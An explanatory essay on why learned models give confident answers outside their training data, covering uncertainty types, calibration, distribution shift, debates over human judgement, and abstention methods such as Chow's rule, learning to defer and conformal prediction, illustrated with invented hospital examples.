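# Limits of learned models' data coverage and the role of human judgement in high-stakes decisions

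## Why a learned model gives an answer to every case

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from example data rather than hand-written rules. Family doctors in the United Kingdom use one, QRISK3, to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Researchers publish thousands of clinical prediction models every year, and most give a single figure for a patient's risk without showing how uncertain it is (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*). The figure looks the same whether the model's data included ten thousand similar patients or none. Where mistakes are serious, someone or something therefore has to detect when the data are not enough to support a decision.

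### Fitting a function to examples

A learned model is built from past cases, each with features, such as a patient's age or the pixels of a scan, and a known outcome, such as whether a tumour proved malignant. The developer chooses a family of functions that turn features into predictions, and a loss, which is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. An algorithm then searches the family for the function with the lowest average loss on the past cases. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes this average as an estimate of the expected loss on future cases, which is what the developer wants to minimise. The estimate normally rests on the assumption that future cases come from the same source as the past ones.

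An invented example shows what happens when they do not. A hospital has the records of several thousand surgical patients aged 30 to 65 and wants to predict a complication from age alone. It uses logistic regression, a standard method that works with log-odds: the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The method assumes that the log-odds follow a straight line as age rises. The algorithm tries a height and a slope for the line, computes a risk for every patient and adds up the penalties. A 60-year-old with a predicted risk of 23% adds about 1.5 to the total if the complication occurred and about 0.3 if it did not. The algorithm adjusts the line until the total stops falling, and settles on

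log-odds = −6 + 0.08 × age

with the risk then equal to 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). At age 40 the log-odds are −2.8 and the risk is about 6%. At 60 they are −1.2 and the risk is 23%. Both ages lie inside the training range, meaning the set of cases that the training data represent, and the hospital can check both figures against its records. At 95 the log-odds are 1.6 and the risk is 83%.

The data included no patient within thirty years of age 95, yet the 83% comes with no warning. The procedure could not have produced one, because the formula only multiplies, adds and converts, and it works on any number. The sum of penalties had no term for a 95-year-old, so the fit neither favoured nor ruled out any particular risk at that age. The figure came entirely from the straight line, which the hospital had assumed.

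The same records would fit equally well with the assumption that the log-odds rise as before until age 65 and then stay level. The two models agree about every patient in the data, but the second predicts a 31% risk at age 95. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point more generally by considering all the functions in the chosen family that are compatible with the data. If the family is narrow, these functions may agree even about a case far from any example, but that agreement disappears when the family is widened. A user who looks only at the output cannot tell that the agreement came from the assumption.

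The model's confidence, meaning the probability it attaches to its own answer, does not help either. Suppose the hospital treats a risk of 50% or more as a "yes" and anything lower as a "no". The model then answers "no" for the 60-year-old with 77% confidence and "yes" for the 95-year-old with 83% confidence. Its confidence is lowest at age 75, where the log-odds cross zero, and then rises with each year further from the data, reaching 94% at age 110.

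Larger models also give an answer to every case. A neural network that sorts images usually spreads a total probability of 1 over a fixed list of labels. If the list holds only "cat" and "dog", the network divides the probability for a photograph of a fox between them. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption, meaning that the model works as though no other classes existed. Models can also be confident and wrong on ordinary test images. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a photograph that a well-known image network mislabelled "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty. A developer can add a rule for withholding answers, but fitting alone does not supply one.

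### What "enough data" can mean

A decision can lack data in several ways, which call for different remedies. The 95-year-old's problem is poor data coverage, meaning that the training data don't represent cases like theirs well. Coverage can also be poor when no single value is extreme. Riley and colleagues note that risk estimates are less certain for people with uncommon combinations of characteristics, so a 45-year-old with two rare diseases may be as poorly covered as a 95-year-old.

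The hospital has hundreds of patients close in age to the 60-year-old, so coverage is good, but the model's only input is age. Perhaps a third of 60-year-olds have weak lungs and a risk near 60%, while the rest have a risk near 5%. The model gives them all 23%. Another thousand patients would make the 23% more precise but would not show which group this patient belongs to. That requires case information, the facts on record about the single case, which a lung test would supply.

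The outcome may also be impossible to determine from anything measurable beforehand. For example, even with a million recorded tosses of a fair coin and a full description of it, the best forecast for the next toss is still a 50% chance of heads.

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds instead. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the best model and can be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and cannot. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary would settle the second. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, which estimates allergy risk from two blood markers, illustrates both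 kinds of uncertainty. One common combination of markers gives a probability of 0.443 because people with that combination are a mixture of allergic and non-allergic. For a rarer combination, the study had only 36 people, so the estimate itself is uncertain.

Uncertainty from poor data coverage is thus epistemic, and uncertainty from an unpredictable outcome is aleatoric. Uncertainty from missing information about the case doesn't fit clearly into either category. If age is the only feature, the spread among 60-year-olds counts as aleatoric, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* concludes that neither a better model nor a human could predict better. That is true of a human with the same inputs, but a doctor who can order the lung test may be able to predict better. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat the division as relative to the setting, because adding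 a second feature can separate two groups that overlapped on the first and so remove uncertainty that looked irreducible.

However, a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so adding a feature raises epistemic uncertainty as it lowers aleatoric uncertainty. The hospital has records of hundreds of 60-year-olds, but perhaps a dozen with similar lungs, kidneys and medication to this patient's. As the hospital records more details about each patient, fewer past patients match a new one in every respect, so its data may cover each case less well.

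"More data" can mean more data of the same kind or data from elsewhere, and Young (2026) uses this distinction in a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The proof considers two regions of cases, A and B. In region A, every outcome is a fair coin flip. In region B, the outcomes are either all yes or all no, and a hidden switch with even odds decides which. All the training data come from A and carry no information about the switch, so a prediction for B stays at 50% however many cases are collected from A, but a single observation from B would settle it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind will reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere will reduce. The uncertainty about the 95-year-old is largely of the second kind. More patients aged 30 to 65 would fix the slope of the line more precisely within that range but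 would not show whether the line continues beyond it.

### Calibration and AUROC

Developers mostly judge a model by scores computed over many cases. One such measure is calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a risk model is well calibrated, about 23 in 100 of the patients it gives a 23% risk of a complication go on to have it. A doctor who uses that figure to help decide whether to operate relies on the model's calibration.

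The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. It equals the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the complication than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Changing the −6 in the hospital's formula to −5 multiplies every patient's odds by 2.7 and ruins the calibration, but it leaves the AUROC unchanged because the patients' order stays the same.

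Good results on both scores don't show whether the model's data covers a given case. A test set drawn from the same hospital records also contains no 95-year-olds, so it can't be used to check the 83% figure. In Young's example, a model that answers 50% for region B is perfectly calibrated because the switch falls each way half the time. No calibration check would reveal that one more observation could have replaced the guess with the answer.

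In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much risk estimates for the same patient can differ between models that perform well on average. They trained 59,400 models to judge whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, each on a sample of 400 patients. The models differed in the sample drawn, the statistical method, the handling of measurements, and the hospital (in Leuven, Rome or Malmö) that supplied the patients. All the models estimated the risk for the same 100 women. Their average AUROC was 0.92, which is high, but the middle 95% of the estimates for a single woman spanned 0.46 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

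The team then repeated the exercise with training sets of 10,000, which they had to generate synthetically from real records. Where the models differed only in the sample drawn, the larger sets cut the average span from 0.22 to 0.04. Where everything varied, the span fell only from 0.46 to 0.39, and on average 11% of the models still put a patient on the opposite side of the usual threshold for action from the majority. Most of the disagreement therefore came from choices that a user of one finished model never sees. Barreñada and colleagues argue that such a model is still worth using if decisions based on it benefit patients as a group, but that doctors should be careful about what they tell any one patient.

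### When the cases change

Even data with good coverage can go out of date. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on, and researchers classify it by what has changed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the link between inputs and outcome stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population, as in the invented hospital.

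In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but those who have it look the same as before. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, ran a competition on images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. About one training image in twenty showed early cancerous change, but the organisers scored the entries at a rate of one in a hundred, which is closer to that in routine check-ups. Several of the eleven teams ranked the images well, but for most entries only a small share of the flagged images were true cases. For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of normal images. When true cases and normal images are equally common, nine in ten of the images it flags are true cases. With one true case to a hundred normal images,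 only about one in twelve are, even though the detector's AUROC is the same.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how COVID-19 disrupted a sepsis alarm at an American hospital. Fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis, daily alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to stop using the algorithm.

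Butler and colleagues add another kind of shift, in which the same illness produces different inputs, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. They also warn that in healthcare several shifts usually happen at once. This was probably true of the sepsis alarm, since the pandemic changed both how many patients had fevers and what a fever indicated.

Only some of these changes take a patient outside the training range. The 95-year-old is clearly unlike the patients in the training data, so an age check would catch the problem. A feverish patient in 2020 could look just like hundreds in the records, and the model would still be wrong. Researchers disagree about how to define the edge of the training range and what happens beyond it. Valdenegro-Toro tells students that failure there is "almost guaranteed".

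### Three views and four questions

Some people conclude that humans must make the final judgement because a model cannot detect the limits of its own data. Others reply that developers can build models that abstain from a case and leave it to a person. A third group, supported by decades of research on statistical prediction, argues that a fixed formula deserves more trust than the professionals who would overrule it.

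Supporters of human judgement, of abstention and of trusting the formula disagree on four questions of fact: whether models fail beyond their training range, whether a model can detect a case unlike its training data, whether it can tell when a patient's record holds too little to decide, and whether people catch the cases that models get wrong. The argument for human judgement depends on people catching the cases that the model cannot flag. Abstention is worth little unless a model can recognise at least some of the cases it should decline. The argument for trusting the formula is strongest if people who override it introduce more errors than they correct.

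## The case that models answer only within their training range

People who say that models answer only within their training range mean that a model's answers are supported by evidence only inside that range, and that nothing in the model marks where the range ends. The claim is not literally true, since a learned model returns an answer for any input.

1. Developers fit a model to a sample of past cases.
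2. For a case unlike any in the sample, the answer comes from the shape of the fitted function and not from evidence.
3. Fitting rewards agreement with the sample, so it teaches the model nothing about what the sample lacks.
4. The model therefore cannot tell that a case lies outside its range.
5. A person can notice that something is odd, ask for new facts and reason from causes.
6. Costly decisions therefore need a person.

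### Why the errors look senseless

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains the part of this argument that concerns models to readers without technical training, especially in the military. It fits a curve to eleven points close to the parabola y = x². The curve follows the parabola where the points are dense but drifts away in a wide gap between two of them. A more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly up and down there. The model still returns a value in the gap, with no indication that the value is unreliable.

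Proponents use a riddle to show why the resulting mistakes seem senseless to people. Someone asked a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, about a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The question stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, yet the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. "Mother" is the correct answer in the familiar versions of the riddle, which are all over the web and are meant to expose the reader's assumption that surgeons are men. The training text had therefore made "mother" by far the most likely reply to any question worded like this one.

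The altered riddle's wording is very close to the training data and differs only in the detail that decides the answer, so whether a case counts as "inside the range" depends on which differences matter. A patient who looks typical apart from one decisive symptom poses the same problem. Readers of the riddle can catch the mistake immediately because the question contains the right answer, but someone reading a risk estimate of 23% can't tell from the number alone that it is wrong.

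### Causal reasoning and heavier-than-air flight

The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) give the fullest defence of the human side of the argument in *Theory Is All You Need*. They contrast data-based prediction, which extends patterns found in past data, with theory-based causal reasoning, which starts from an idea about causes and uses it to decide what to try next. They imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, when Galileo was defending the view that the Earth moves around the Sun. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre, so Felin and Holweg expect the model would call Galileo deluded.

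On the usual account of rationality, a belief should be as strong as the evidence for it. Felin and Holweg use the term "data-belief asymmetry" for a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence or against it. Psychologists mostly treat such beliefs as bias, but Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge depends on them, because a person who believes something without evidence has a reason to look for some.

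The main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and that the largest flying birds struggled to take off. He concluded that human flight was impossible, and the physicist Lord Kelvin agreed. The record of attempts also suggested that it was impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903.

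The Wrights looked at the same birds and accidents, but they studied how birds hold their wings in a turn and why each earlier machine had failed. They divided flight into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. They also built a wind tunnel, tested wings of many shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated lift. In the terms used for learned models, LeConte extrapolated from a sample of birds with weight as the main feature, while the Wrights chose other features and collected new data.

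Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked this example knowing how it ended, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or merely early. Lilienthal and Langley also believed in flight, so belief alone doesn't explain why the Wrights succeeded where they failed. The Wrights' measurements explain more of the difference. The example also comes from invention, where one success can make up for many failures. A doctor who holds a belief against the evidence risks harming each patient. For medicine, then, the useful part of the argument concerns causes and new tests. Felin and Holweg accept data-based prediction for routine, repetitive decisions, and they allow that future AI might reproduce the reasoning they describe.

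Felin has since offered evidence for the claim that models look backwards, in one of the short essays debating the question in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). The essay cites a study of venture capital investors by Bonelli. Investors who adopted machine learning tools became better at predicting outcomes that followed past patterns, but they were less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, major successes. Felin also presents Ranke-4B as a real version of the 1633 thought experiment. Researchers in Zurich trained this family of language models only on texts from before cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. According to Felin, the models can only summarise how people of the time talked about the future, but the essay gives no test results to support this.

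### Population statistics and the individual patient

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026, *Bioengineering*) applies the argument to patient care, using the example of a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The program flags 95% of patients who have pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If one patient in five has the disease, about 70% of flagged patients have pneumonia. A doctor cannot tell from these figures whether a particular flagged patient has it.

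Toma and Yusupov accept that a model can give a probability for the individual, such as 0.87, but they object that a diagnosis often demands categorical certainty. They say that larger datasets and better algorithms will never close this gap, and that a physician has to bridge it. The X-ray program receives only the X-ray, but a physician may notice other signs before the patient has spoken, such as a guarded walk, a tremor, a worried look between relatives or the fruity breath of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

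No probability short of 1 settles a diagnosis, whether it comes from a model or a physician. Fruity breath suggests ketoacidosis because earlier patients with that smell turned out to have it. If an examination raises the chance of pneumonia from 70% to 95%, the physician has a better estimate, but it is still based on what happened to other patients. The physician adds information about the case that the X-ray program lacks because nobody supplied it. This gap matters in practice, but developers can narrow it by giving a model more inputs.

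Toma and Yusupov also estimate how much of medicine existing programs cover. They calculate that full coverage would take 50,000 to 150,000 programs if every diagnostic task needed its own, with separate versions for disease subtypes, stages, patient groups and equipment. Devices that regulators have cleared cover less than 1% of that. The estimate supports caution about current devices, but a model that handled many conditions at once would not need a separate version for each.

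### Which steps hold

Part of the argument is logical. A learned model is by definition fitted to a sample, so where there are no examples, the shape of the fitted function determines the answer. That answer can still be right. A quadratic fitted to eleven evenly spaced points on the parabola y = x², with x running from 0 to 3, correctly predicts 100 at x = 10 because it has the right shape. A straight line fitted to the same points predicts about 29. A correct causal theory likewise gives a person the right shape for cases nobody has seen. How often models in use go wrong on unfamiliar cases is an empirical question.

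Although fitting teaches a model nothing about what its sample lacks, a separate check can detect when a new case falls outside the model's range. The invented hospital has no outcomes for 95-year-olds, but it has its patients' ages, so a second program can raise an alarm when a new patient's age falls outside their range. Toma and Yusupov recommend alerts of this kind. Stadelmann and colleagues list several methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, but object that these treat the symptoms and that a model can still fail confidently in unexpected ways. A fitted function therefore cannot recognise unfamiliar cases on its own, and how well added checks do so has to be measured.

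Such checks miss cases that look familiar but whose meaning has changed, as fever's did for the sepsis alarm during the pandemic. Stadelmann and colleagues give a hypothetical military example. A targeting program ranks a site highly because its features match hostile sites in earlier conflicts. An officer who knows the area recognises that civilians started using sites like this for their own supplies after the training data were collected. Comparing the site with the training inputs would not reveal the problem, because they match. The officer has more recent information than the program, but a person without local knowledge would lack it too.

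The claim that people can notice oddities, ask for facts and reason from causes is empirical, and it covers three separate abilities. A doctor might be good at explaining an odd finding but poor at spotting it among hundreds of normal ones. The conclusion that high-stakes decisions need a person also requires evidence, which the earlier steps don't supply, that people do better on the cases in question than the model, or than a model that refers some cases to people. In the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School argues that the proper standard is a fallible human expert rather than a perfect reasoner, and cites a German study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities. Accountability could still be a reason to want a person to decide, but that is a separate argument.

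### A doctor with limited experience

Much of the argument applies equally to people. A surgeon's experience is also a sample, and if it covers only patients aged 30 to 65, it contains no outcomes for 95-year-olds. To treat one, the surgeon has to extend a habit or a theory, and may not realise how far. Felipe Csaszar, a strategy researcher, objects to Felin and Holweg in the same debate that humans, too, learn only from past experience. Stadelmann and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that all learning, including human learning, needs some prior idea of which patterns to look for.

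Felin and Holweg answer that people produce far more than their experience can account for. By their estimate, a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while language models in early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion word-sized pieces of text, more than 350,000 times as much. Yet children say things they have never heard. This is good evidence that people generalise from less data than models do, but it doesn't show that people recognise when a case falls outside their experience. Someone who draws broad conclusions from few examples relies more on prior assumptions and has fewer examples to test them against.

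The other half of their answer is that people choose which data to attend to and can produce new data. This is the stronger half, because it means a person's sample is not fixed. The surgeon can order a heart scan, call a colleague who treats older patients, or postpone the operation. These options help only if the surgeon first notices that the patient is unusual.

### Can a model form theories and test them?

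Other replies dispute the claim that models cannot theorise or experiment. Rosco Hunter (2024), in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, asked a language model whether a table is conscious, and it answered no. When he told it to play a creative scientist who justifies unexpected phenomena, it gave an argument that a table might be conscious. Prompting can thus make a model state a belief that goes against the evidence, but it doesn't help the model pick which contrarian beliefs are worth testing. Hunter also argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, which a model could learn to choose much as it learns to choose words. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that cannot act on its surroundings cannot create new knowledge about them.

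Lakhani replies that the Wrights built on thirty years of research and failure, and that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, which AI can do faster than people. In his essay, Felin responds that there are astronomically many possible combinations and most are useless, so something has to single out the few worth trying, as a theory of flight did for the Wrights.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, think Felin and Holweg underestimate newer language models, which write out intermediate steps, check them and correct mistakes. Developers train some of these models on problems whose answers a program can check. These models also learn from the results of their own attempts, which weakens the claim that their only inputs are things people have already written. Kempt and Lavie still consider this reasoning brittle, because the models lack common sense and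 direct experience of the world.

Some of the evidence for the original argument is also out of date. *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a 2025 column by Felin and Mari Sako in Communications of the ACM, states flatly that AI has no mechanism for predicting well beyond its training data. It supports this with ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything in a model's training data. People clearly beat every model on ARC at the time. Models' scores on ARC and on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, have since risen sharply.

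The writer Stephen Downes remarks that Felin and Holweg's argument sounds great until language models start producing theories. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared theories from models with theories from human scientists. On two of four tasks, predictions from the models' theories were more accurate. The models also abandoned theories more quickly when new data arrived, possibly because they wrote a fresh answer each time instead of revising a belief. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a less favourable assessment of AI in social science, finds that AI states theories well but cannot identify a genuinely new mechanism or recognise when existing frameworks are inadequate. Both assessments could be right, since a theory can predict well without containing a new mechanism. The second weakness is more serious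 for high-stakes decisions, because unfamiliar cases require recognising when a framework no longer fits.

How much these replies help in medicine depends on the kind of model. QRISK3 is designed to compute a risk from a fixed list of facts, so it cannot request another blood test as a doctor can. A language model that can question the patient and request tests could gather new facts, but whether it does so when it should is an open question.

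## The case that models can be built to abstain

Engineers who build abstaining models accept that fitting a model to data cannot by itself reveal what the data lack. But they argue that developers can add a second component that checks each case, or the model's output for it, and determines whether to release the answer. Recognising the model's limits then becomes an engineering problem, and developers can measure how well they have solved it.

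*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to combine a predictor with a rejector, the component that decides when to abstain. The rejector can filter cases before they reach the predictor, using only the case itself. It can run after the predictor and use the predictor's confidence. Or the developer can train both as a single model, with "no answer" as a possible output. A filter works with any existing predictor and makes it clear why a case got no answer, but it cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes which cases are hard.

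### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should withhold its answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and referring the case to someone else costs a fraction d of an error. If the model is right with probability c, answering costs 1 − c on average, while referring costs d. Answering is the cheaper choice when

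1 − c ≤ d, or equivalently c ≥ 1 − d.

If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 80%. How far its confidence is above that threshold makes no difference. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to train models that learn which side of the threshold a case falls on without estimating the probability itself. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so a referral more than half as bad as an error is never worth making.

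In the hypothetical hospital, whose model predicts a surgical complication from age alone, Chow's rule with an 80% confidence threshold refers every patient aged 58 to 92 to a doctor. This includes the 60-year-old, for whom the model predicts no complication with 77% confidence, even though the hospital can check that patient's risk against hundreds of records. The rule accepts the model's prediction of a complication for the 95-year-old because its confidence is 83%, but the hospital has no way to check that patient's risk.

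Some errors are usually more serious than others, so later researchers extended the rule to compare the expected loss from each answer with the loss from referral. Suppose missing a complication is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a referral is half as bad as a false alarm. The hospital should then accept "no" only when the risk is below 5% and "yes" only when it is above 50%. It would now refer even the 40-year-old with a 6% risk to a doctor.

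*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold for abstaining is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This helped on satellite and aerial images, but someone still has to choose the thresholds using cases with known answers.

The penalty for declining to answer also affects how developers train and select language models. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, examines four well-known benchmarks that give zero points both for a wrong answer and for declining to answer. In Chow's terms, d equals 1, so abstaining never improves a model's expected score. Even a blind guess on a question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average. Ravikumar proposes scoring correct, wrong and withheld answers separately. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost four and declining scored zero,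 answering would raise a model's expected score only when its confidence was above 80%, just as when d is 0.2. Ravikumar also cites an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues on 20 datasets, in which training language models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, though that average comes from only two pairs of models.

### Trading answers for accuracy

A hospital may find it hard to say how bad a referral is compared with an error. It may find it easier to set a maximum error rate for the answers it releases, or to say that its doctors have time to review 30% of cases. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that all three approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by the expected loss from answering, answer those below a threshold and withhold answers on the rest. The approaches differ only in where they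 put the threshold. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) explains that, to answer 70% of cases, a developer computes the model's confidence on cases kept out of training and sets a confidence threshold that 30% of them fall below.

When a model answers fewer cases, its error rate on those it does answer normally falls. *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides* reports that its model was about 93.5% accurate when it classified every slide. When the model abstained on the 16% of slides where it was least confident, accuracy on the rest rose to 97.27%, and when it abstained on half, accuracy reached 99.48%.

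At these rates, the model would make about 65 errors per 1,000 slides if it never abstained, 23 if it abstained on 160 slides and 3 if it abstained on 500. The first 160 slides sent to a pathologist would therefore include about 42 that the model would have got wrong, or one in four. The next 340 would include about 20, or one in seventeen. Avoiding each further error takes more of the pathologist's time, and these counts exclude any mistakes the pathologist makes.

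The gain depends on how the confidence scores rank the cases. If the model were no more confident on slides it got right than on slides it got wrong, withholding half the slides would leave its accuracy at 93.5%. Franc and colleagues show that the score need not be a probability, as long as it ranks cases correctly by expected loss. A poorly calibrated model can therefore still abstain well when the share of cases it answers is fixed.

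### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

A low confidence score mostly identifies ambiguous cases, where the model has relevant examples but cannot separate the possible answers. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, the cause may be randomness in the outcome, missing information about the case, or a type of model that can't represent the true relationship, and more data of the same kind won't solve any of these problems.

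Novel cases are those that the training data covers poorly. They can come from changes in populations and practices, a broken sensor, or an attacker who constructs an input to mislead the model. To reject such cases, a developer usually estimates how common similar cases were in the training data and withholds the answer if they were too rare. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a medical example in which Van der Plas and colleagues added a filter that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

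Choosing the threshold is harder for novelty than for ambiguity. Chow's rule requires an estimate of the chance of error, which the hospital can make for 60-year-olds by counting past outcomes. The hospital has no outcomes for 95-year-olds, so it cannot work out whether an answer would risk more harm than a referral. The developer has to decide how unusual a patient may be before the program declines to answer, and a strict limit will make it decline for many patients for whom the model would have been right.

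### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, as though the person receiving the case were equally good at all of them. Learning to defer drops that assumption. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, compare the model with the person on each kind of case. If all errors cost the same, the model should hand over a case when

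chance that the person is wrong + cost of review < chance that the model is wrong.

Comparing the model with the radiologists on each case can reverse the decision that a confidence threshold would give. Suppose the model is 75% sure about a blurred scan, but radiologists are right on only 70% of scans like it. The case should stay with the model, even though the model's confidence is low. If the model is 90% sure about another scan and radiologists are right on 99% of similar ones, the case should go to them as long as a review costs less than 9% of what an error costs. Chow's rule is the special case in which the radiologists' chance of being right, minus the cost of review as a share of the cost of an error, is the same for every scan.

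To apply the comparison, a developer needs to know how well the person performs. Mozannar and Sontag train a model on cases for which they have both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The model has one output for each possible label and one for "defer". Training rewards the model for giving more weight to the correct label and, if the expert was right, to "defer" as well. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, this procedure finds the best possible division of cases between model and expert.

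Training both parts together matters most when the model is too simple to handle every case. In one illustration, patients fall into a larger group that the expert always classifies correctly and a smaller group that a straight line can divide. A straight-line model fitted to all the patients to reduce average error does badly on both groups. If the model can defer, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, and records of past decisions can show where that information helped, even if they don't show what it was.

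Collecting those records is expensive, because someone has to pay experts to judge cases whose answers are already known. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) therefore studies ways to train with fewer expert judgements when several experts are available. The deferral component is also a learned model with its own training range, so at the invented hospital its training data would contain no evidence about whether the surgeon or the model does better with a 95-year-old.

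### An example with 1,000 cases

In an invented example, a hospital's model receives 1,000 cases and is confident enough to answer 700 of them. It gets 4% of these wrong, which makes 28 errors. It abstains on the other 300, of which it would get 25%, or 75 cases, wrong. If the model answered every case, it would make 103 errors.

If clinicians review the 300 withheld cases and get 10% wrong, they make 30 errors and the total falls to 58. If those cases are hard for people too, and the clinicians get 30% wrong, they make 90 errors and the total rises to 118. The hospital would then pay for 300 reviews and end up with 15 more errors than if it had used the model alone. Abstention reduces errors only if the clinicians' error rate on these cases is below 25%, which a low average error rate across all cases doesn't guarantee.

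The better clinicians prevent 45 errors in 300 reviews, or about one for every seven reviews. By the deferral rule, even their reviews are worth doing only if the time a review takes is worth less than 15% of the harm from an error, where 15% is the difference between the two error rates.

In the same example, the hospital also receives 50 unfamiliar cases. The model states a confidence of 0.97 for each but is wrong about 30 of them (60%). If the stated confidence were accurate, there would be only one or two errors. A threshold of 0.97 or lower would send none of these cases to clinicians. A higher one would send all of them, along with every familiar case with a stated confidence of 0.97 or less, which would defeat the purpose of automating the easy cases.

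With the better clinicians, the total is 88 errors in 1,050 cases. The error rate among the model's own answers has almost doubled, from 4% to 7.7%. A test on the original 1,000 cases would not have revealed this increase, because it included none of the 50. To prevent these errors, the hospital needs a separate check for novelty or some other source of information about the cases.

### Conformal prediction

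Threshold methods depend on the quality of the model's scores, but conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds even when the scores are poor. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and the developer chooses how often the set must contain the true answer, for example 90% of the time.

To apply it, the hospital could set aside 99 patients whose records were not used to fit the model. For each, it records the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A patient with a predicted risk of 23% gets 0.23 if the complication occurred and 0.77 if it did not. The hospital takes the tenth-lowest of these numbers as a cutoff, say 0.25. For each new patient, the set then includes every outcome that the model gives a probability of at least 0.25.

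The 60-year-old has a 23% risk of a complication, so the set contains only "no complication". A 64-year-old has a 29% risk, so the set contains both outcomes. The hospital can treat a set with one outcome as an answer and a set with both as an abstention.

The 90% comes from ranking the new patient's number with the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from those set aside, this number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The set misses the true outcome only when the number is among the ten lowest, which happens 10% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. A worse model will usually return more sets containing both outcomes, and so answer fewer cases, but its sets will still contain the true outcome 90% of the time.

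The argument requires the 100 patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Patients drawn at random from one unchanging population meet this condition. Including the 95-year-old breaks it, because everyone set aside was between 30 and 65. The model gives the other outcome a probability below the cutoff, so this patient's set contains only "complication", but the guarantee doesn't apply to that set. A change in the patient population over time also breaks the condition. If the hospital whose sepsis alarm failed during the pandemic had calculated a cutoff from 2019 patients, the 90% guarantee would not have applied to patients in 2020.

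Even for exchangeable patients, the 90% guarantee is an average over everyone. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) contrasts it with the much stronger guarantee that the set will contain the truth 90% of the time for each kind of patient. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have a common condition and 100 have a rare one. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, they do so for 855 + 45 = 900 patients, or 90% overall. Patients with the rare condition cannot rely on that figure, because their sets contain the truth less than half the time.

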